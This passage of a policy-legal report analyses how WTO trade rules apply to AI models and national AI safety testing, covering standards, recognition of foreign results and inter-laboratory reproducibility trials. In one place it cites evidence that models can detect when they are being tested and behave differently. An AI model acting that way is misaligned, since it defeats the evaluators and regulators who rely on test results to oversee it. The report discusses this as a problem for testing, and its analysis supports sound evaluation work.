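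On the other side, a download has no physical form and does not pass through customs. The customer often gets a licence with conditions instead of full ownership, and the developer may continue to supply updates and support. The EU has long favoured this view and, according to Sekine, sides with the countries that would apply GATS even to content that companies can also sell in physical form.

Both sides can appeal to technological neutrality, the idea that legal treatment should not depend on the means of delivery. A WTO panel endorsed it in *US – Gambling*, a dispute over American restrictions on internet betting. The panel held that a promise to admit a foreign service covers every means of supplying it, including the internet. But betting was already a service before it went online, so the same principle could suggest that software sold on disk as a good remains a good when it is downloaded.

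A download could also fall under both treaties. In *EC – Bananas III*, the Appellate Body accepted that one measure can affect trade in both goods and services and be subject to the rules on each. This seems the most likely outcome for a broad AI law. If a country banned the supply of untested powerful models, the law would apply to disks, downloads and online access. A panel could examine it under the TBT Agreement where it concerned products and under GATS where it concerned services, and the government would have to satisfy both.

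### The lapsed ban on customs duties

WTO members have avoided settling whether electronic transmissions are goods or services since May 1998, when they promised to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions" without defining the term. Later that year they asked their councils on goods and on services to study electronic commerce, but the question remains open, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026).

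Jose describes three readings of the promise. The narrowest covered only the signal that carries a film, for example, and let governments charge duty on the film itself. An intermediate reading covered things that used to come in physical form, such as books, music and software, but not services. It would probably have covered downloaded weights but not a chatbot's answers. The broadest reading covered everything that companies send electronically. The EU has argued that transmissions can be services, to which customs duties do not apply.

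The promise lasted only as long as members kept renewing it, and no government could enforce it through a WTO dispute. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The promise lapsed at the end of the month. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a text that 164 members supported, though both had been willing to accept a shorter extension. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary one. Law360 reported that the WTO's General Council still had no agreement in October.

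Smaller groups have made the promise among themselves. Twenty-three members, including the United States, have applied it since 8 May 2026. An overlapping group of 67 has concluded an Agreement on Electronic Commerce with a similar rule, but opposition has kept it from becoming a recognised WTO agreement. In October the United States objected even to the WTO's director-general acting as the agreement's official depositary, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

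Now that the promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed, governments have more freedom to treat downloads as goods, since customs duties normally apply to goods. The lapse did not itself make downloads goods. Indonesia created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods in 2018, but it set the duty at zero and has since promised the United States that it will remove the heading. If a government did charge duty on downloaded models, an exporting country could argue that the same government must also treat them as products when it tests them. Governments may never charge such a duty, because officials would need to establish what a download is worth, where it came from and when it entered the country.

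### What follows if GATS applies

Some GATS duties cover all services, including the duty to publish rules and, apart from listed exemptions, most-favoured-nation treatment. But a government has to open its market to foreign suppliers, and treat them as well as domestic ones, only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, and it may have attached conditions to those commitments. Two countries could therefore introduce identical AI tests and have different obligations.

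The schedules mostly follow a classification from 1991. *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, a book chapter on trade law and online platforms, notes that the classification has an entry for fax services but that even search engines do not clearly fit any of its categories. AI makes the problem worse because a chatbot that answers a question about a divorce might be supplying data processing or legal advice, and a country may have opened one of those sectors but not the other.

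An old commitment can cover a new technology. China had promised to let joint ventures with foreign companies distribute sound recordings. When the United States complained that these ventures could not distribute music online, China replied that it had joined the WTO before it had any such business. The Appellate Body ruled in 2009 that the commitment covered online music. China made a similar argument against the United States in 2020, when the United States moved to restrict the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. China said that American commitments on advertising, computer services and other sectors covered them.

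Commitments on services that people used to perform raise another difficulty, because GATS compares the treatment of like services and it is unsettled whether an AI tutor is like a human one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana, 2022), a thesis on AI and trade in services, lists "likeness" among the uncertainties. If AI and human tutors are alike, and most of a country's foreign tutoring services use AI while most domestic tutors are human, a test that only AI tutors must pass could amount to discrimination.

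#### Article VI on technical standards

GATS has no equivalent of the detailed TBT rules on conformity assessment. Article VI covers licensing requirements, qualification requirements and "technical standards", but it left most of the rules to later negotiations, and members have never agreed on a general set. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* describes common rules on these three subjects that 70 members have negotiated, but the rules bind only the participants.

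Until general rules exist, Article VI:5 applies. Suppose a country opened its market for computer services in 1995 and now requires foreign chatbots to pass a safety test for dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour. A country that challenged the test would have to show that chatbots are computer services and that the test is a licensing requirement or technical standard. Sekine thinks requirements such as human oversight under the EU's AI Act would probably qualify as technical standards, because they concern the characteristics of the service or how a company supplies it.

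The complainant would then have to show that the test undermines the commitment and fails at least one of three conditions. The test must be based on objective and transparent criteria, be "not more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service", and, if it is a licensing procedure, not itself restrict supply. Even then, the complainant would win only if no one could reasonably have expected such a test when the country made its commitment.

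AI safety tests fit these conditions badly. A test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon protects third parties, and has little to do with the quality of the service for an ordinary customer. The complainant could argue that the test is therefore unnecessary, and that no one in 1995 expected tests of this kind. The importing country would answer that everyone expected governments to regulate dangerous technology, including technology that did not yet exist.

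#### Article VII on recognition

Article VII says that a government "may" recognise licences, certificates or experience from another country, so unlike Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, it creates no duty to accept foreign results. Its main purpose is to keep recognition open to other countries. If Britain and Japan agreed to recognise each other's certificates for AI companies, both would have to give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join the agreement or negotiate a similar one. If Japan recognised British certificates without an agreement, it would have to let other countries show that their certificates deserved the same treatment.

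The TBT Agreement only encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements, so GATS does more for countries left outside such agreements. But its Article VII concerns the authorization, licensing or certification of service *suppliers*, so it would more easily cover a certificate for a company's risk management than a test report on one of its models.

| | TBT Agreement | GATS |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All products | Many duties apply only in sectors a member has opened |
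| Strictness | No stricter than necessary | Limited by Article VI:5, in opened sectors |
| International standards | Governments must use them as a basis, with exceptions | A panel must take account of those the government applies |
| Foreign test results | Accept them whenever possible, if satisfied | Recognition is optional but must not discriminate |
| Advance notice | Notify many drafts and consider comments | Publish by the time the rule takes effect, except in emergencies |

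GATS is stronger than the TBT Agreement in some respects. Article VI:2 requires an objective and impartial review of decisions that affect a service supplier, whereas the TBT Agreement requires only a procedure to review complaints about testing. An outright ban may also be harder to defend under GATS. In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a limit of zero suppliers, which Article XVI forbids in a sector that a member has opened without reservation.

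A government can still rely on the exceptions in Article XIV, which include measures necessary to protect health or maintain public order. It must then prove that the exception applies, whereas under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement the complainant must show that a rule restricts trade more than necessary. A separate security exception has a clause on war and other emergencies in international relations, but Sekine thinks this clause would not cover the AI Act in peacetime. The exception's clauses on services that supply the military and on obligations under the United Nations Charter do not require an emergency, so they could justify the Act if their conditions were met.

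### AI laws notified to the WTO

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee on 11 November 2021, in document G/TBT/N/EU/850. The notification covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product, and listed aims such as consumer protection, health and safety. China later raised a trade concern about the draft in the committee. South Korea and Vietnam have also notified AI laws under the TBT Agreement. By June 2025, members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products, including connected devices, drones and medical software.

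These notifications suggest governments find the TBT Committee a useful place to discuss AI rules, but they are weak evidence about the law. A government loses little by notifying a law that the treaty turns out not to cover, but it breaches the treaty if it fails to notify one it was required to notify. Under the Vienna Convention, the later practice of a treaty's parties can help to show what the treaty means only if it establishes that they agree on the meaning, and a few notifications by a few members fall far short of that.

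The EU's own conduct is hard to reconcile. It has long treated content that companies deliver online as a service, yet it used the procedure for product rules to notify the AI Act, which covers stand-alone software. The Act also reads like a product law. Companies must put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, which is also used on physical goods such as kettles, and importers must check that they have done so. In a dispute, the EU could say that it notified the whole Act because part of it clearly concerned products, or as a precaution.

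### Where the legal analyses differ

Soprana's later article, *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), finds that the AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI could conflict with both treaties. It argues that the Act is a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement because it applies to identifiable products, lays down their characteristics according to risk, and is mandatory.

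The palm oil dispute between Malaysia and the EU supports this argument. The panel held that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a fuel, even though only one of two chemically identical fuels might qualify. By the same reasoning, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system. But the AI Act also regulates how companies manage risk, choose training data and keep records. In *EC – Seal Products*, the dispute over the European ban on seal goods, the Appellate Body required a sufficient link between a production method and the product's characteristics. Rules on training data may meet that requirement because the data shape how the model behaves, but some record-keeping rules probably do not.

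Sekine also accepts that AI can involve both goods and services, but analyses the Act mainly under GATS because of the EU's position on digital content. Sekine's conclusion is more favourable to the EU. A ban on systems that fail the Act's requirements may breach a commitment under Article XVI, but the EU could justify it under Article XIV by showing that the ban contributes enough to its aims and that a less restrictive measure would not achieve them. Sekine still considers GATS, which dates from 1994, poorly suited to judging AI rules.

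The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because Soprana asks whether the strictest part of the Act could conflict with the treaties, while Sekine asks whether the EU could defend the Act if it did. Their choice of treaty is the more important difference, because it determines which duties apply and who has to prove what. *The WTO in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Daniele, 2025), a University of Geneva thesis, develops a framework for deciding when an AI rule falls under the TBT Agreement, GATS or both, and identifies gaps in each treaty.

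No WTO panel has ruled on whether an AI model is a product. The TBT Agreement probably covers rules for AI in physical products, and GATS probably covers rules for AI that people use only online. Either agreement could cover rules for downloaded weights.

### Government purchasing

Even if an AI model is a product, Article 1.4 excludes the specifications that government bodies set for their own purchases. A health ministry could require an unusually strict test before buying a diagnostic model for public hospitals, and no one could challenge the test under Article 5.1.2. If the ministry also barred private hospitals from using untested models, the exclusion would not cover that rule because it would not concern the ministry's own purchases.

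The *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* (1994) contains a similar exception in Article XIII. The agreement's rules on most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment do not apply when governments buy services for their own use and not for commercial resale.

A separate WTO treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement, does regulate government purchasing. Its parties must not use technical specifications or conformity assessment to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The agreement binds only the WTO members that have joined it, covers only the purchases they have listed, and has an exception for purchases essential to national security or defence.

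The purchasing exclusion could therefore give governments a good deal of influence over AI testing. A developer that must pass a test to win public contracts may find it cheaper to sell the same version of the model to everyone. China relied on the exclusion when it narrowed some of its proposed cybersecurity rules to cover only government procurement.

### Rules on training and internal use

Some of the most ambitious AI safety proposals would apply before a company has anything to sell. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation for leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model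 to help build the next one.

If the United States passed such a law and applied it only to work in the United States, the waiting period would slow American developers but would not keep out foreign models or treat them worse than American ones. Foreign governments would therefore have little to complain about under the TBT Agreement, and American companies could not bring a WTO case against their own government.

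GATS might still matter to a foreign company with an American laboratory, because it also covers services supplied through a local branch. The company would have to supply a service in a sector that the United States had opened. Even then, a discrimination claim would probably fail if the law treated the company the same as its American competitors.

If the United States also made the waiting period a condition of selling foreign models to Americans, a Chinese or French developer would have to prove that it had waited, and the rule would then affect trade. It would still be hard to classify. Two models could behave identically even if only one developer had waited 90 days, so the wait looks like a production method with little connection to the product's characteristics. Under *EC – Seal Products*, the rule might not count as a technical regulation, though other WTO rules on goods or services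 could apply.

Outside testing is easier to classify. If the government required developers to have each finished model tested before selling copies of it, the test would resemble an ordinary conformity assessment procedure, and Article 5's limits on strictness and delay would probably apply. Those limits would probably not apply if the same evaluators tested the same model while the company was using it only for research, because no product would be on the market.

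## The argument that trade law will bring AI safety tests together

Where an AI model counts as a product, the duties to use international guides and accept trustworthy foreign results would probably apply to AI safety tests. Some politicians and trade specialists expect them to make national tests more alike. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. International standards for testing AI exist or will soon be complete.
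2. They are specific enough for a laboratory to test a model against them.
3. Governments will use them, because the TBT Agreement requires it or because it is easier than inventing their own.
4. Accredited laboratories can then produce results that other countries accept.
5. National AI safety tests therefore converge.

### Standards published and in preparation

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The subject matter of these standards casts doubt on the first step of the argument, even though ISO and the IEC are the bodies governments most often accept as international.

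The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how companies manage AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibilities for AI, assesses risks and reviews its own work. Auditors can certify the company, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors. A company could be certified even if its chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent.

SC 42's work on testing is newer. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers choose their techniques based on the risks of the particular system.

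Two further parts of the same series are closer to AI safety testing. Part 7, which ISO registered as a project in April 2025, will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, will cover systems that answer written prompts with text. ISO's website lists its scope as quality assessment, "which encompasses safety". More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April 2026 meeting that considered it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

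Article 5.4 of the TBT Agreement also applies to guides whose completion is "imminent". In mid-2026 Part 8 was still at ISO's preparatory stage, when a working group drafts the text before the national ballots, so a government could reasonably argue that completion was not imminent. It probably doesn't matter under Article 5.4 that these parts are technical specifications, because the article refers only to "guides or recommendations". ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or countries are not ready to agree on a full standard.

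The European Union has asked for its own standards to support the AI Act. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write them in a committee, JTC 21, which had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May. Publication of the cybersecurity standard is planned for January 2027.

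| Document | State in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation manages AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | How to choose and apply tests for AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In preparation | Red teaming |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In preparation | Quality and safety of systems that generate text |
| EN 18286 | Adopted | Quality management at AI providers |
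| prEN 18228 | Draft | Risk management |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Protecting AI systems from attack |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each of the European standards against the Act and may then list it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only once the standard is listed.

Most WTO members cannot join CEN or CENELEC, so European standards create no duty for other countries under Article 2.4. They are also some evidence against convergence, because JTC 21 wrote a separate management standard for the AI Act when ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. If another country complained, the EU would argue that the international standard could not achieve the Act's aims.

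### What a laboratory could test

A laboratory that tests kettles needs to know how to run the test and what result counts as a pass. None of the scopes above mentions a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, such as a limit on how much an AI system can help with a biological weapon. Only the two unfinished ISO parts are due to include methods that might measure such capabilities.

SC 42's work on ordinary performance is more specific. One published series covers the robustness of neural networks, and drafts cover accuracy in classification and language processing. A regulator could use these to assess a scanner that looks for tumours. The European cybersecurity draft is also fairly concrete, with criteria for judging whether a measure addresses a given vulnerability. But it concerns attacks on an AI system, while a government worried about dangerous capabilities wants to know whether the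 system could carry out attacks for its user.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) promotes common product rules. Its 2024 model arrangement, *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence*, warns that no standard can describe an AI system fully enough for compliance to show that the system is safe. The system can behave differently under similar conditions, and a testing body cannot look inside it. UNECE recommends listing the situations a product may face, identifying what could go wrong in each, and testing the most probable and most dangerous ones. The remaining risk must then be tolerable, but each government would still decide what it tolerates.

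Another difficulty is that AI capabilities can grow substantially while a testing standard is being developed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models for the government, estimated in November 2025 that the models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In July 2026, 15 months after ISO registered the red-teaming project, Luxembourg's data sheet still listed the testing series as under development. Capabilities that double every 4.7 months would grow about ninefold in that time.

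Specific tests go out of date as models improve. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that all leading models had solved the institute's basic cyber tasks by February 2026. A much harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, four publicly released models with closed weights had completed it, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, completed it in one of ten attempts.

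This objection is weaker for a test with a pass mark than for one that ranks models. If every new model can complete the network attack, the test can no longer measure how far a model exceeds the pass mark, but it still shows that each one has that capability, which may be all a regulator needs to know.

A detailed AI standard ages quickly, but standards bodies can instead set the procedure and let testers replace the tasks. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, works this way and has lasted for decades across very different products. An AI standard of this kind may outlast several generations of models, but it does less to make national tests alike. Two governments could both follow TS 42119-2, identify different risks and run tests that have nothing in common.

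### Guidance from government institutes and developers

More detailed guidance exists outside ISO. Government testing bodies have cooperated since 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

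UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement in February 2026, including that evaluators should state their aims, estimate uncertainty and report their methods so that others can repeat the work. Its five open questions included what evaluators should keep secret and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

The network finished its first guidance document in July. It covers the choice of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, and elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can). This could help a laboratory more in practice than a management standard would. UK AISI does not mention thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its description of the document.

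If the network's existing members decide who may join, a panel probably would not treat the network as an international standardizing body, for the same reason that the dolphin treaty did not qualify. China, which has some of the leading AI developers, is not a member. The network could avoid the problem of its own status by submitting its text to SC 42.

Developers' own organizations face a similar obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, admits firms that build the most advanced models, and most countries have no such firm. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, has broader membership and runs a benchmark that grades models. MLCommons' *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* reports that Meta's model of that name received an overall rating of "Good" in French, with separate grades for hazards such as weapons of mass destruction. The grades are based on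 the model's answers to a set of prompts, so they measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers but are weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve with its help.

### Why governments might use the standards

The legal duty to use international standards probably does not apply to models that people use only online. Even where it does apply, Article 5.4 lets a government depart from a testing guide for national security reasons. Tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would often fall under that exception, so the duty is weakest for the tests that matter most to AI safety.

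Convenience may therefore be the better reason to expect common tests. A country with few AI specialists would save a good deal by adopting a test designed elsewhere, and its exporters would benefit if foreign buyers already accepted the results. Choosing which test to adopt is harder. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from Google's charitable arm, refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. Companies often don't know which to follow, and small governments could have the same problem.

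The European Parliament has endorsed using trade law for this purpose. Its non-binding resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), warned that different compliance rules could fragment markets. It asked the European Commission to use international standards and the WTO's TBT rules to keep those differences from becoming unjustified trade barriers, and called for a WTO working group on AI.

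The same resolution calls on the EU to promote its own approach to AI "as an international standard", with the AI Act as a benchmark. Much of the convergence the Parliament wants would therefore be on European terms. Other governments have similar ambitions. CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the institutes' network. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, calls for widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity" under a system centred on the United Nations. Support for common standards in general is easy to find, but it does not show that these governments would accept the same one.

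Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, makes a more modest case in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a paper for a conference of parliamentarians. Benifei (2026) writes that the WTO "is not an AI regulator". He aims for interoperability through shared vocabulary, compatible documents, comparable audits and ways to recognise equivalent results. Countries would keep different rules, but proving compliance with each would cost less. This outcome is more plausible than identical tests, and it fits Article 6 of the TBT Agreement at least as well as it fits the duties on standards.

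Benifei also cites the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, which projects that AI could raise global trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, with the gains depending heavily on whether poorer countries get access to the technology. The projection covers AI's effect on trade as a whole, so it does not indicate how much common safety tests would add. Benifei says the TBT Agreement helps by promoting transparency and the use of international standards. The Parliament's resolution makes the same point in nearly the same words two months later, which suggests a shared source more than independent support.

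#### A weak standard as a ceiling

A common test may be easy to pass. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and a standard that has to satisfy dozens of countries tends to leave out whatever those countries dispute. Once the standard exists, a developer facing a stricter national test can complain that the government has departed from it.

The government can answer that the standard would not achieve its aims, and the complaining country would probably have to prove otherwise, as in *EC – Sardines*. The complaint would be weak if every model scored well on the standard's test but the government could show that some of those models had helped testers plan an attack. Governments also gain no presumption of compliance by following a testing guide, so they have less legal reason to stop at the international minimum than they do with product rules.

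The European Parliament envisages a "global minimum floor of protections" with like-minded countries going further. Whether countries exceed that minimum probably depends on their capacity as much as on the law. The UK can design its own tests and explain them to a WTO panel, but a smaller country may adopt the international version because it lacks the resources to defend anything else.

### Terms for foreign testing bodies

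The EU's AI Act requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to carry out the conformity assessment for some high-risk AI. Under Recital 127 of the Act, it is appropriate, in line with the TBT Agreement, to help countries recognise each other's assessment results wherever the assessment body is located, as long as the foreign body meets the Act's requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU. Under the recital, the European Commission should also actively pursue such agreements.

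Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a body from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body if it meets the same requirements as European ones or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Accreditation is not enough for a laboratory from a country without such an agreement, however competent its staff. Older recognition agreements do not solve this problem by themselves. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for instance, does not cover stand-alone AI.

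An exporting country could argue that such a blanket condition conflicts with Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, because that article does not make acceptance depend on a treaty. The EU would reply that an agreement is the usual way to arrange the consultations and laboratory designations that Article 6.1 allows. That answer seems adequate if the EU is willing to negotiate, but much less adequate if it refuses to talk to a country with competent laboratories.

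The timetable has also slipped. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most duties on high-risk systems from August 2026, and those on AI in products such as lifts and toys from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards were late. Foreign assessment bodies have little reason to seek approval to carry out assessments that companies do not yet need.

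Even with agreements in place, Article 39 would do little for tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers assessments of high-risk *systems*, such as AI that identifies people by their faces. For the most powerful general-purpose *models*, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools", and the Commission's AI Office supervises. Because no notified body has to test the model, there is no foreign certificate to recognise.

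#### The UNECE arrangement

UNECE's arrangement is broader, because it covers products and services with embedded AI in any country that adopts it. It matches the type of assessment to the risk:

| Risk | Suggested assessment |
|---|---|
| Low | None, or at most the supplier's own declaration |
| Limited | Supplier's declaration |
| High | Independent assessment |

UNECE's arrangement quotes Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement in full and lists documents that governments could use, including ISO/IEC 42001. A government agency that adopts the arrangement signals that it will accept independent assessments of a product's AI based on the same principles, even if the countries have no recognition agreement. UNECE also recommends regular audits after sale because online updates can change AI products.

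This arrangement comes closer than any other document to the fourth step of the argument, but adoption is voluntary. In an announcement, UNECE calls the method "non-binding" and promises projects for particular sectors, such as medical devices, electrical appliances and toys. Agencies that adopt it would also have to accept assessments based on general principles, which requires more trust than accepting a report that a switch cut off at the right temperature. Some of the listed documents, such as an OECD recommendation on AI and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics, contain nothing a laboratory could measure.

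### Whether two laboratories get the same result

Regulators accept a foreign test report on a kettle partly because they expect their own laboratory would get the same result. Government institutes have begun to check whether different laboratories get the same results when they test AI.

In October and November 2024, AI safety institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the model Llama 3.1 405B. They used public benchmarks on harmless subjects because the aim was to compare methods. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

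| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after correction | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the mathematics questions, the American and Singaporean teams gave the model the same worked examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The three institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write before that answer. The corrected scores are within two points of each other.

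The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other teams gave it basic instructions. No one had made a mistake, but if the pass mark had been 80%, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

Three months later the network published a second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking tasks. The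 institutes started from a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce hardly helped. Laboratories may therefore not need to match every detail of a test to get comparable results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, so laboratories that use different tasks can expect different results.

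Chance also affected the results. Each model attempted every task ten times. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. A laboratory that ran each task only once could easily get a different result the next day. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that laboratories could reduce the problem by running each task about five times.

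The institutes tried using other AI models to judge tests for fraud and leaks of private information, because reading thousands of records of an agent's actions is slow. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one AI judge disagreed with human raters on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, usually because the AI judge was more lenient. The raters could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked, so the true disagreement may be larger.

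Even the written accounts disagree. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse when the institutes raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and that Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. A regulator who relied on the summary to choose settings would apparently adjust the wrong model.

These exercises are also weaker evidence about laboratories in general than the number of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and translated tests into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published one set of results, which does not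 show whether they would have agreed working separately.

Research outside government supports the same conclusion. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that puts evaluation results into a common format, reran fourteen public benchmarks on three models and compared the scores question by question with the official records. On one benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of the scores matched. On another, the same published procedure had selected different questions in the rerun than in the official run, so the scores could not be compared.

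Developers' safety claims are harder to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) rates the reproducibility of the safety conclusions that developers publish with new models as "near zero", because outsiders cannot trace the method. This rating is a judgment, not a measurement, and comes from a position paper that argues for stricter rules. The paper also cites evidence that models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If a model does this, two laboratories could get the same result and both be wrong about how it behaves in use.

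Access to models is a further obstacle. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the British and American institutes tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. A laboratory in Kenya with an ordinary customer account could test only the public versions, which have the safeguards on, and accreditation would not change that. Adan and colleagues describe an existing standard for evaluators, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions on access, computing resources, independence and openness about methods. An evaluator could meet the standard only if developers granted the necessary access.

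### Whether national tests would converge

Early agreement may lock in poor methods. If ISO had issued a standard in 2025 that let AI judges score agents without human checks, many countries might now be using a method that is wrong about a quarter of the time. Europe's standards bodies have already accepted less scrutiny to finish standards sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the comment stage for a delayed AI standard ends favourably, they may skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version.

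CEN-CENELEC calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and work on the next version is to begin immediately after publication. The main reply to the objection is that standards can be revised, which ISO's technical specifications also allow for. A better reply is that shared methods can expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in separate national tests. The institutes found the error in Singapore's mathematics score only because three of them had run the same test. This supports common trials now and binding standards later, which is roughly the order the institutes and SC 42 are following.

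Governments can converge on rules for AI when they have a specific product and a stronger treaty, as they have with cars. Countries in a 1958 UN agreement on vehicles recognise each other's approvals, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. They now have a common regulation on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185, and a parallel text under a second agreement from 1998. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, experts are to propose at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029.

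Even in vehicle regulation, AI testing is unfinished. According to a proposal from early 2025, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for vehicles. The common vehicle rules were also written outside the WTO, by regulators who had worked together for decades under a treaty that obliges members to accept each other's approvals. Article 6 of the TBT Agreement instead leaves each government to decide whether it is satisfied with another country's procedures.

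The institutes' network also grew without trade law requiring it. If its methods spread, TBT rules may then help by giving exporters a reason to cite those methods and a committee where they can complain when countries depart from them. That would probably bring test procedures closer together before it affected pass marks. Two countries could get the same score from the same hacking test on the same model, and one could still ban the model while the other allowed its sale.

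## The argument that trade law will limit national AI testing rules

Governments can use Articles 5 and 6 of the TBT Agreement to attack an AI safety test as well as to spread one. Some consumer advocates and lawyers therefore expect trade law to restrict what a country may test for and how. Their argument has four premises:

1. A country requires AI models to pass its own safety test.
2. The test has features that trade rules disfavour, such as long waits or demands for secret information.
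3. Another government objects.
4. The country weakens the test because of the objection, or because it fears one.

The first premise already holds for some kinds of AI. China has required a security assessment for many public chatbots since August 2023, and the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems.

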